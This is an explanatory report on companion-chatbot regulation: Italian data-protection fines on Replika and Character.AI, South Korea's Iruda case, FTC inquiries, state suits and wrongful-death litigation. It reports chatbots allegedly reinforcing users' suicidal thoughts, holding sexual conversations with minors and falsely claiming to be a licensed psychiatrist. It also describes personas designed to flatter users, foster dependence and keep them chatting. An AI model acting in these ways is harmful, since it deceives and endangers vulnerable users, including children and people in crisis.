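# How countries regulate companion chatbots differently, and how global products respond

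## What companion chatbots are and why regulators single them out

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship with a person. People treat these chatbots as friends, confidants, romantic partners or characters in a long-running story. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known products sold for this purpose. Many people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or China's Doubao, whose makers do not sell them as companions.

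Since 2023, governments have used different legal tools against companion chatbots, from an Italian data-protection order to a Chinese national rule against designing for emotional dependence. These differences matter because a provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public and bears the legal duties) may offer the same characters in many countries.

### How providers build a companion

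Companion chatbots are built on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever they receive. A model has no fixed character, so providers give it one by retraining it and by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). The result is a persona, a named character with a stable personality that either the company or the user sets.

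Memory allows a companion chatbot's persona to last across conversations. A language model by itself retains nothing from one chat to the next, so the provider's software stores details, such as a sister's name or an exam on Thursday, and adds them to the text from which the model generates its next reply. The user can then get a question about the exam on Friday. New York's official description of AI companions includes this recall of personal details, along with personalities that adapt to the user and design that keeps people engaged (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*).

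Companion personas express affection, and commercial pressure can make them more affectionate. The developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). A company that selects for replies that keep people chatting will probably end up with warm, agreeable ones. Some products also message users unprompted. Avatars, voices and romantic or sexual features are common.

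Users usually know that they are talking to software and grow attached anyway, according to Fraser and colleagues. This is a problem for any law that relies mainly on reminding them. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed in the 1960s that people responded socially even to Eliza, his very crude conversational program. Psychologists later found that language, back-and-forth exchange and a familiar social role are enough to trigger such responses.

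A general-purpose chatbot can have most of the same features as a companion chatbot. It writes in the first person, it may have a memory, and its users can supply a persona. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) summarises a Stanford report that calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The report came out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) summarises a briefing for the European Parliament that includes only chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction.

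Whether a law covers ChatGPT depends on how it defines companion chatbots. California's 2025 statute exempts systems that people use only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, so it appears to cover ChatGPT. New York's 2025 law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, and Fraser and colleagues could not tell whether it covers ChatGPT.

### Products and users

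Character.AI, XiaoIce and Replika each had millions of active users by 2025. Chai and Nomi are smaller rivals. Large technology companies have also entered the market. Meta has deployed companion-style chatbots, and Elon Musk's xAI added companions to its Grok app, including a character that pushed sexually explicit role-play. According to Knox and colleagues, the app's iOS version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up at the time. The toy company Curio sells talking stuffed animals for children as young as three.

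How many people use companions depends heavily on what a survey counts. In May 2026, 27% of American adult internet users had used a language model for at least one social or emotional purpose in the previous six months, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). But the list of qualifying purposes included amusement. Within that 27%, one in five had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, which works out at roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Most of the group were not on companion apps: 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% Google's Gemini, against 8% for Character.AI. (Those shares cover use for any purpose, so they do not show where the intimate conversations took place.)

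The share is much smaller when counted by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The two findings are compatible because many people confide in a chatbot occasionally but ask it for information and writing help far more often.

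Regulators worry most about young people, who have higher rates of use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. *Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy, 2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in Britain had interacted with an AI companion, and about half of those were regular users.

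Age limits have done little to keep children off chatbots. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which surveyed 1,211 children and teenagers, found that 36% of American 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among teenagers the share was 77%, although only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Widespread use need not mean attachment, and a good part of it is surely homework. Still, an earlier American survey, covered in The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025), found that about a third of teenagers discussed serious matters with AI companions instead of people.

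### The deaths that regulators cite

The first case became public in Belgium in 2023. A father took his own life after conversations in which a companion chatbot on the Chai app reinforced his suicidal thoughts. His widow told reporters that he would still be alive without those conversations.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a sustained romantic exchange with a persona on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Both families have sued. In their complaint, summarised by Stanford Medicine (2025), the Raines say Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help and came to use it as a confidant. They allege that it encouraged and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. His case widened the debate beyond products sold as companions, since OpenAI markets ChatGPT as an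 assistant.

Lawmakers have cited these cases as their reason to act. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's 2026 bill, argued that regulation must prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents" when she signed the bill, as Gioino reported in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (2026).

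The cases are weak evidence of causation, and Fraser and colleagues, who want more regulation, concede that the cases establish no general causal link. Much of what the public knows about them comes from bereaved relatives and their lawyers. People in despair also look for someone to talk to, so some people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot that made no difference, and chatbots are used widely enough for this to happen often. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of activity involves suicidal thoughts or intent. Fraser and colleagues calculate that, with some 800 million users, this amounts to more than a million such conversations a week. But with so many users, even a low rate of dangerous replies would reach a great many people.

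Fraser and colleagues call the deaths "sentinel events", meaning single grave cases that reveal a plausible mechanism and so justify a closer look. The recurring features are long, emotionally intense exchanges, a chatbot with a human-like manner, replies that reinforce a harmful belief, and no effective interruption or referral to a person who could help. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because coroners and doctors rarely record a dead person's conversations with AI.

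There is still little evidence that chatbots cause emotional harm across whole populations, though a growing body of research finds correlations between chatbot use and such harm, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not determine which came first. Researchers have shown directly that the products can generate harmful material. Investigators who posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika easily elicited inappropriate dialogue about sex, self-harm and violence, Stanford Medicine reported. This is decent evidence for limits on content, but it is less informative about whether a long, affectionate and outwardly harmless relationship does damage, the question behind much of the newest law.

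### What users get from them

Users mostly describe the experience as good. In the American survey of May 2026, 59% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes agreed that it gives them the support they need, and 51% that talking to it helps when they are stressed or upset. After a conversation, 77% often or sometimes felt better, while 16% felt worse. About a quarter would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for all their social needs. The Imagining the Digital Future Center also recorded complaints. The chatbot at times agreed too much with 35% of users, by their account, and 27% said it seemed to be trying to keep them talking.

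In YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia*, three in ten Australians said chatbots helped them communicate or connect with other people. Nearly a quarter of the youngest adults surveyed said they would sometimes rather stay home with a chatbot than go out with friends. According to the Stanford report that Linthicum summarises, chatbots can also offer a low-stakes way to practise social skills, room to explore one's identity, and support for people who have no other source of it.

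These are self-reports, and someone who feels better after a chat can still be lonelier after a year. Some people felt worse after confiding in a chatbot, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. More Americans believe that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than believe they help, as Yam reported in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). Even so, banning a companion outright takes something from people who value it, some of whom have few alternatives. Regulators should consider that loss when assessing every rule, including rules for minors.

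### Three kinds of measure

Fraser and colleagues sort the regulatory responses into three groups. Access and content limits, which the paper calls "locks and blocks", keep certain users out or stop certain outputs, through measures such as age checks or a ban on sexual material for minors. Relational measures, such as reminders that the chatbot is not human or a rule against inducing emotional dependence, address the bond that forms between user and chatbot over months. Accountability duties make the provider answerable to someone outside the company through published reports, complaint systems, a regulator's powers or a private right of action, which lets individuals sue.

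The paper compares the 2025 laws of New York and California with Australia's online safety code and OpenAI's own policies.

| | New York and California | Australia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and content limits | No age gate; referral of suicidal users to crisis services; in California, limits on sexual material for minors | Age checks or blocks on harmful output, depending on the assessed risk | Age prediction and blocks on harmful output |
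| Relational measures | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Few explicit ones | Transfer of distressed users to a less emotive model; alerts to parents |
| Accountability duties | In California, a private right of action and annual reports | Complaint system, annual reports, safety staff, fines of up to A$49.9 million | Little outside scrutiny |

OpenAI's rules went furthest on relationships, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. Australia had strong enforcement and hardly any rules on relationships. Fraser and colleagues judge the Australian model the most balanced and would add a general duty of care. The paper discloses that Ciriello holds an honorary advisory affiliation with the Australian regulator. Its categories also overlap a little. It classes crisis referral as a content limit and transferring the user to another model as a relational measure, though both respond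 to a user in distress.

A moderator can judge a post on a public website by itself, but a companion chatbot's conversations are private, and a thousand individually unobjectionable messages may add up to a dependence that no filter would catch. This is the case for relational measures, although they are much harder to draft than a ban on a type of image.

New York's second law, which Hochul signed in October 2026, prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, imply a relationship with the user, or flatter the user. In Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck objected that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes a violation.

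### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **February 2023:** Italy's data-protection authority orders Replika to stop processing Italian users' data.
- **March 2023:** The Belgian death linked to Chai becomes public.
- **February 2024:** Sewell Setzer III dies in Florida.
- **April 2025:** Adam Raine dies in California.
- **8 May 2025:** New York's legislature passes the state's first companion rules as part of the budget, as WSKG (2025) reported.
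- **26 August 2025:** Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
- **September 2025:** Australia's eSafety Commissioner registers the safety code that covers chatbots.
- **October 2025:** California enacts SB 243, its first companion chatbot statute.
- **5 November 2025:** New York's first companion law takes effect.
- **February 2026:** The British government promises to close the gap that leaves some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, according to The Star's *How Canada's draft chatbot law stacks up on global scene*.
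- **10 June 2026:** Canada's government introduces a bill that would place chatbots under a new Digital Safety Commission.
- **15 July 2026:** China's rules take effect, with a ban on virtual companions and romantic partners for under-18s.
- **September 2026:** California enacts a law requiring annual child-safety risk assessments and independent audits of chatbots.
- **October 2026:** Eight American states sue OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, as Levy reported.
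- **28 October 2026:** New York's governor signs the ban on unsafe companion features for minors, in force from 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

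## Data-protection orders: Italy against Replika and Character.AI

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to stop Replika. Italy had no law on companion chatbots at the time. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting, storing and using it. A companion chatbot processes personal data whenever it reads a message or recalls the name of a user's sister. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or prohibit processing. A company that may not process its Italian users' messages cannot answer them, so a data-protection order can shut down the whole product in Italy.

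### The urgent order of February 2023

Press reports of tests on Replika prompted the case. The Garante then examined the sign-up process and found that Luka, the San Francisco company behind the app, asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot carried on even when users said they were under age, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). It was also unclear who the app was for, because the app stores rated it for people over 17, while Luka's terms of service barred only under-13s and let older minors use it with a parent's permission.

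The central legal argument was that Luka had no valid contract with minors who used Replika. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal bases, which include the user's consent and the need to perform a contract with the user. Apps commonly rely on contract, on the grounds that they need the data to provide the service the user asked for. But under Italian law a minor cannot make a contract for a service that involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data, and Luka's privacy policy did not make clear what other legal basis it might have. Luka also could not tell minors from adults, which is largely why the Garante applied the limit to every user in Italy.

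The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and ignoring it would have been a criminal offence. The Garante's president signed it alone, under an emergency rule that gives the full board up to thirty days to ratify such an order. Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy.

The Garante was concerned about more than children's data. Luka advertised Replika as a way to lift users' mood and calm their anxiety, and the Garante thought that features that affect mood could increase the risk to emotionally vulnerable people. This is the closest it came to objecting to users' relationships with the chatbot, but it did not treat the concern as a separate breach.

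### The conditions for reopening

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended the block, in its decision no. 280, on six conditions. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists them. Luka had until 28 July to meet the first four:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register;
- put an age gate, a screen that asks for a date of birth, on every registration page;
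- add a cooling-off period, so that a minor whom the gate had refused could not simply type in another date;
- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use.

It also had to submit two plans fifteen days before reopening. One was to keep out under-18s, possibly with software that analyses how users write. The other was to let users flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

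None of the six conditions limited affection, memory or romance. A Replika could have met all six while telling an adult user it loved her and begging her not to log off. Luka restricted sexual conversation in 2023, but the conditions did not require this. In July 2023 the company reported that it had complied and would apply the measures in Italy once it reactivated the service.

### The fine of April 2025

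The Garante opened sanction proceedings in February 2024, and Luka did not reply. On 10 April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It judged the company's practices as they stood on 2 February 2023, the date of the urgent order, so later fixes could not undo the breaches.

| GDPR rule | What it means | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6) | A company must know which of the six grounds justifies each use of data | Luka mentioned contract and consent in general terms without tying them to particular uses, and gave no basis for training its model |
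| Transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13) | Users must be able to find out what happens to their data, in language they understand | The privacy policy was in English only, did not say that the service was for adults, gave no storage periods and misled users about transfers to the United States |
| Data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) | A company may process only the data its purpose requires | Luka processed children's data for a service it reserved for adults |
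| Responsibility and protection by design (Articles 24 and 25(1)) | A company must build in safeguards from the start and be able to prove it | Luka had no age check, either at registration or during use |

Data minimisation usually concerns how much a company collects about each person, but the Garante inventively applied it to whole groups of people. Luka said it served only adults, so it had no need for any child's conversations.

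The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for each use of users' data. It left open whether contract, or the company's "legitimate interest" in improving its model, could be a valid basis. Some reports describe a broader finding. Reuters, for example, reported that Replika lacked a legal basis for processing users' data (Pollina, in *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million*).

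The Garante also made no finding on the argument about minors and contracts. It dropped the charge about minors' consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so needed no legal basis for processing their data. This is hard to reconcile with the terms of service it had cited in 2023, which allowed teenagers to use Replika with a parent's permission. The Garante instead used capacity to contract as a reason for checking age, since a company that relies on contracts has to verify that its users are able to make them.

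By 2025 Luka had an age gate, but it was easy to get around. A child who had lied at sign-up could later enter the true date of birth in the profile and keep the account. A user the gate had just refused could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by switching to a browser's incognito mode and registering with a different email address. The language analysis mostly missed indirect signs of youth. If users said outright that they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

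The Garante gave Luka thirty days to fix these defects and the remaining faults in its privacy policy, which was still available only in English. The published decision omits the Garante's reasoning for the size of the fine.

### Whether Replika is banned in Italy

Accounts differ on whether the Garante renewed its ban in 2025. The lawyer Frederick Bingham wrote in an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Garante had "reaffirmed its ban". That appears to be a mistake, because the authority had suspended the block in June 2023, and in 2025 it ordered Luka to bring the service into line with the law. *AI*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national authorities coordinate their work, lists a fine and a compliance order but no ban.

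Italy seems to have no order in force that bars Replika. It is less certain whether Luka serves Italian users today, since the company could choose to stay out.

An appeal against the decision is pending, according to a note on Garante privacy's *AI*, the press release of 19 May 2025, so the fine may be overturned. The press release also announced a second inquiry, into how Luka trains its model. The Garante asked what kinds of data the company uses, how it assessed the risks, and whether it anonymizes the data. As of late July 2026, Garante privacy's *Press Room*, a selection of the authority's announcements in English, listed no result from that inquiry.

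### The smaller fine on Character.AI

The Garante opened its case against Character.AI on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into Character Technologies over alleged GDPR violations*. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company that runs the service, €158,000, or about a thirtieth of Luka's fine.

Character.AI, unlike Replika, openly allowed teenagers to use its service. The company told the Garante that its age gate stopped under-16s in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from creating accounts. But *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* (Mancino, 2026) reports that in a technical check in April 2025, a tester registering as an Italian user gave an age of 15 and was able to create an account. Mancino treats this as an example of how easily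 children get past a self-declared age, but it looks like a more basic failure to enforce the rule, because the tester declared an age below the limit.

Much of the rest concerned paperwork. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company was late in naming an EU representative and in preparing its impact assessment, a written study of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. Its privacy notices were also deficient. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* lists Article 25(2), on protection by default, which means that protective settings apply unless the user changes them. It does not list Article 6, on the legal basis for processing data.

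The remedies resemble those in the Replika case. Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante* reports that Character Technologies had 120 days to add a cooling-off period for minors it had already refused and to make existing minors' profiles private by default. These measures cover access and profile visibility but do not restrict what characters may say to minors who use the service.

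Press accounts of the decision give no reason for the smaller sum. The Garante did not fault Character Technologies' legal basis, which may explain part of the difference. It also credited the company with improvements during the inquiry, though Luka had made improvements too. The number of users does not obviously explain the difference, since each service had millions of active users by 2025.

### How one authority can act alone

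Under the EU's one-stop shop, a company with an establishment in one member country normally deals with that country's data-protection authority for its processing across the Union. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where some of its decision-makers worked, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge. But it supplied no company name, address or registration, and its terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante rejected the claim.

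The GDPR also applies to a company with no EU establishment if it offers its service to people in the EU. In that case, each national authority can act on its own territory. Garante privacy noted that Luka had confirmed that it had served users in Italy when it reported blocking them.

An order of this kind applies only in the country that issued it. The EDPB classes Replika as a national case, and neither its summary nor the Italian decision mentions a matching order from another authority. The French and German authorities enforce the same regulation, but the Italian order did not oblige them to act.

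A provider can also move a case away from a national authority by establishing itself in another EU country, as OpenAI did in part. The Garante opened sanction proceedings over ChatGPT in January 2024. On 15 February the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment, and other national authorities passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The Garante referred only the breaches it considered ongoing. It kept those it considered complete, including the lack of age checks, and fined OpenAI €15 million that November.

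The court of first instance in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because a company's new establishment changes which authority is competent if it is set up before a final decision, even for breaches that have already ended. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

A companion provider facing an Italian fine could therefore set up a genuine establishment elsewhere in the EU and have the case transferred. If Luka could now prove that its Dutch establishment existed before April 2025, its fine would presumably be at risk under the same reasoning. Urgent measures are harder to escape because, as Tribunale di Roma noted, Article 66 still lets any authority concerned take provisional steps for up to three months when people's rights need immediate protection. The Garante has used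 emergency blocks readily, including against ChatGPT in March 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

### South Korea and the data behind Iruda

South Korea's privacy regulator had already acted against a companion chatbot on different grounds, namely the conversations its developer used to build it. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Iruda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It withdrew the chatbot within weeks, after Iruda produced slurs against minorities and users complained that it was revealing real people's details.

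Scatter Lab had built Iruda from messages it collected through two earlier apps. On one, Science of Love, people submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to find out how a partner felt about them. In April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. It found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services, and the company treated logging in as consent. The commission held that people seeking romantic advice could not have expected their messages to be used to build a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent.

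Iruda returned in 2022 with a new model. The commission had objected to the source of the intimate language, which a company can change without making its persona less intimate.

The Garante is examining a similar question in its second Replika inquiry. Luka says it improves its model with users' reactions, satisfaction ratings and short snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. This is more careful than what Scatter Lab did. But a snippet can identify someone without naming them, and removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis.

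### Where privacy law stops

Privacy law has some influence over a user's relationship with a chatbot. For instance, the right to erasure lets a user who wants to break away have the stored record of the relationship deleted. Article 9 could go further, because it generally requires a company to get explicit consent before using data about health or sex life, which users routinely share with companions. The Garante cited Article 9 in its urgent order, and Luka replied that users had given explicit consent by sharing these details spontaneously. That argument is weak, since telling a chatbot about one's depression is different from agreeing to how a company uses the information. But the Garante left Article 9 out of the charges it brought in 2024, so it never ruled on the point.

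Even a strict ruling would have governed only the personal data a companion chatbot may collect and keep. An adult in Milan could read a clear privacy policy in Italian, pass a reliable age check and agree to every use of his data. None of the breaches the Garante found would then apply to his case, even if he spent six hours a day with a persona that acts hurt whenever he leaves.

The emergency order also cut off every Replika user in Italy at once, including adults who had come to rely on the chatbot and the emotionally vulnerable people the Garante wanted to protect. The Garante did not discuss this drawback, and it made no provision for a gradual shutdown or a warning to users.

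## Consumer-protection actions and lawsuits in the United States

American officials have mostly pursued companion chatbots under general laws against cheating or injuring customers. These laws apply even where no law defines a companion chatbot. They cover a company's promises and its product's behavior toward users, so they could in principle apply to a persona that acts hurt when its user leaves, which the Italian orders did not address. But whoever brings the case usually has to show that the company misled someone or caused an injury.

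### How the general law applies

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar laws. When the FTC announced a group of cases in 2024 against companies that had used AI to deceive customers, its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said existing law had no exemption for AI.

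A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. Advertising a chatbot as a treatment for depression without evidence would be deceptive, and the FTC would not have to prove that anyone got worse. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

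Emotional dependence doesn't fit well under the legal tests for either deception or unfairness. Most users know they are talking to software, so a chatbot's affection may not deceive them in the legal sense. The unfairness test seems to fit better, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the injury is usually financial or to health, and emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough. A lawyer would have to connect the dependence to a financial loss or an illness.

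### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025, the advocacy groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika, for deceptive and unfair practices. Their complaint was 67 pages long, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

The allegations about marketing are more conventional. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) explains that the groups accused Luka of aiming its advertising at vulnerable people. Encode's Adam Billen said Luka promised users a girlfriend and therapist who would cure their loneliness and treat their mental illness. The groups also alleged that Luka used false testimonials and misrepresented research on the app's benefits. A regulator can check each of Luka's marketing claims against the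 evidence.

Second, the groups argued that Luka designed Replika to make users dependent. They alleged that the chatbot sent intimate messages early on to get people attached, and that the app offered paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. The argument about upgrades is clever because it presents an emotional harm as a financial one, but it would not help a user who spends every evening with the app and never pays.

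Anyone may file such a complaint, and the FTC has no duty to act on it. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against Luka since.

### The FTC's information orders

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Luka was not on the list, despite the complaint against it eight months earlier.

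The companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land. The FTC asked how they made money from users' engagement, developed and approved characters, and tested for harm before and after release, as Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) sets out. It also asked what they did to limit use by children and what they told users and parents about the risks. The questions about engagement and characters concern central decisions in building a companion, and the Garante had asked nothing comparable. Honest answers would help anyone drafting a relational rule.

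As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers or brought a case based on them. It opened a wider investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but the subpoenas concern safety incidents with advanced models, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and have little to do with companionship.

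### Lawsuits by the states

The states have been quicker to sue. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Attorney General Russell Coleman filed it on 8 January 2026 and also named the company's two founders as defendants. According to Mountain Top Media's *Kentucky sues AI chatbot maker*, he alleged that Character.AI's chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with minors, promoted drugs and alcohol, and encouraged self-harm, while the company marketed the service as safe for minors.

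Kentucky's consumer-protection claim is that families were misled into believing the service was safe. The state also sued under its data-protection statute over missing age gates and parental consent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. That claim is similar to the Italian case against Replika. Kentucky wants changes to the product and penalties of at least $2,000 per violation. Character Technologies told reporters that it had gone well beyond its legal duties by ending open-ended chats for American minors, according to Legal Reader.

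Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under a different kind of law, the Medical Practice Act. Its Department of State, which licenses doctors, filed the suit on 1 May 2026. An investigator posing as a man with depression had talked to a character called "Emilie". It allegedly told him that it was licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors* (2026). Law Commentary's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.AI, Alleging Chatbot Posed as Licensed Healthcare Professional* reports that when he asked about medication, the character allegedly replied that advising him was within its remit as a doctor. The Shapiro Administration asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop such claims while the case continued.

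A state can enforce a licensing law without finding an injured patient, and the law also protects adults. But the remedy is narrow, because Emilie could stop claiming to be a psychiatrist and still talk to a depressed man every night. It is also debatable whether a chatbot can practise medicine, and Character.AI displays notices telling users to treat what characters say as fiction. The Consumer Federation of America and about twenty other groups had made a similar argument to the FTC in June 2025 about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reported that the groups objected to false promises of confidentiality as well as false credentials.

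Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI in December 2024 over children's privacy and safety, and another in August 2025 into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental-health tools. It is unclear whether either investigation has led to a lawsuit. The suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania do not appear to have reached judgment before Character Technologies went bankrupt in October 2026. Eight states sued OpenAI the same month, extending consumer-protection claims to a general-purpose chatbot.

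### The wrongful-death suits

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers relied largely on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. They argued that Character.AI was defective because it let children use it, presented its characters as real people, and did not intervene effectively when a child talked about suicide.

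The plaintiffs suing Character Technologies had good reason to call its chatbot a product, because American courts routinely hold carmakers liable for bad brakes but rarely hold publishers liable when a book's ideas lead a reader to harm. The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, just as it protects novels and video games.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

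The distinction between design and speech is easier to apply to a missing age check than to a character's affection. When a character tells a 14-year-old that she loves him, her words result from a design choice but may also count as speech. If a higher court decided that chatbot output is speech, claims about age checks and warnings could probably survive, but claims about what the character said would be vulnerable. Any American law that restricts how a persona expresses itself would face the same problem.

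In January 2026, Character Technologies agreed to settle five family lawsuits, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google also settled. The families did not disclose what they received. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused a death, and no higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges.

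The Raine family made a similar case against OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence through features such as memory and a tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it could also support the family's case, because ChatGPT continued the conversation despite repeatedly detecting the danger.

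Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month in California, and six of them concerned adults. Four were about suicides, and in the other three the plaintiffs said they had suffered delusions or mental breakdowns after long use of ChatGPT. So adults or their families can sue under American liability law, at least once dependence has ended in a death or a psychiatric crisis.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

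Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Investors had once valued the company at $1 billion. When it filed, it had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI's bankruptcy had causes beyond the lawsuits. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Developing and running the models was expensive, and much larger companies were competing for the same users.

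Bankruptcy automatically stops private lawsuits against the company. A state can continue a suit to enforce its laws, but it must seek any money alongside other creditors. A buyer can usually acquire the business without taking on its old debts. Families who had not settled may therefore recover little from Character Technologies, although they can still pursue other defendants such as Google.

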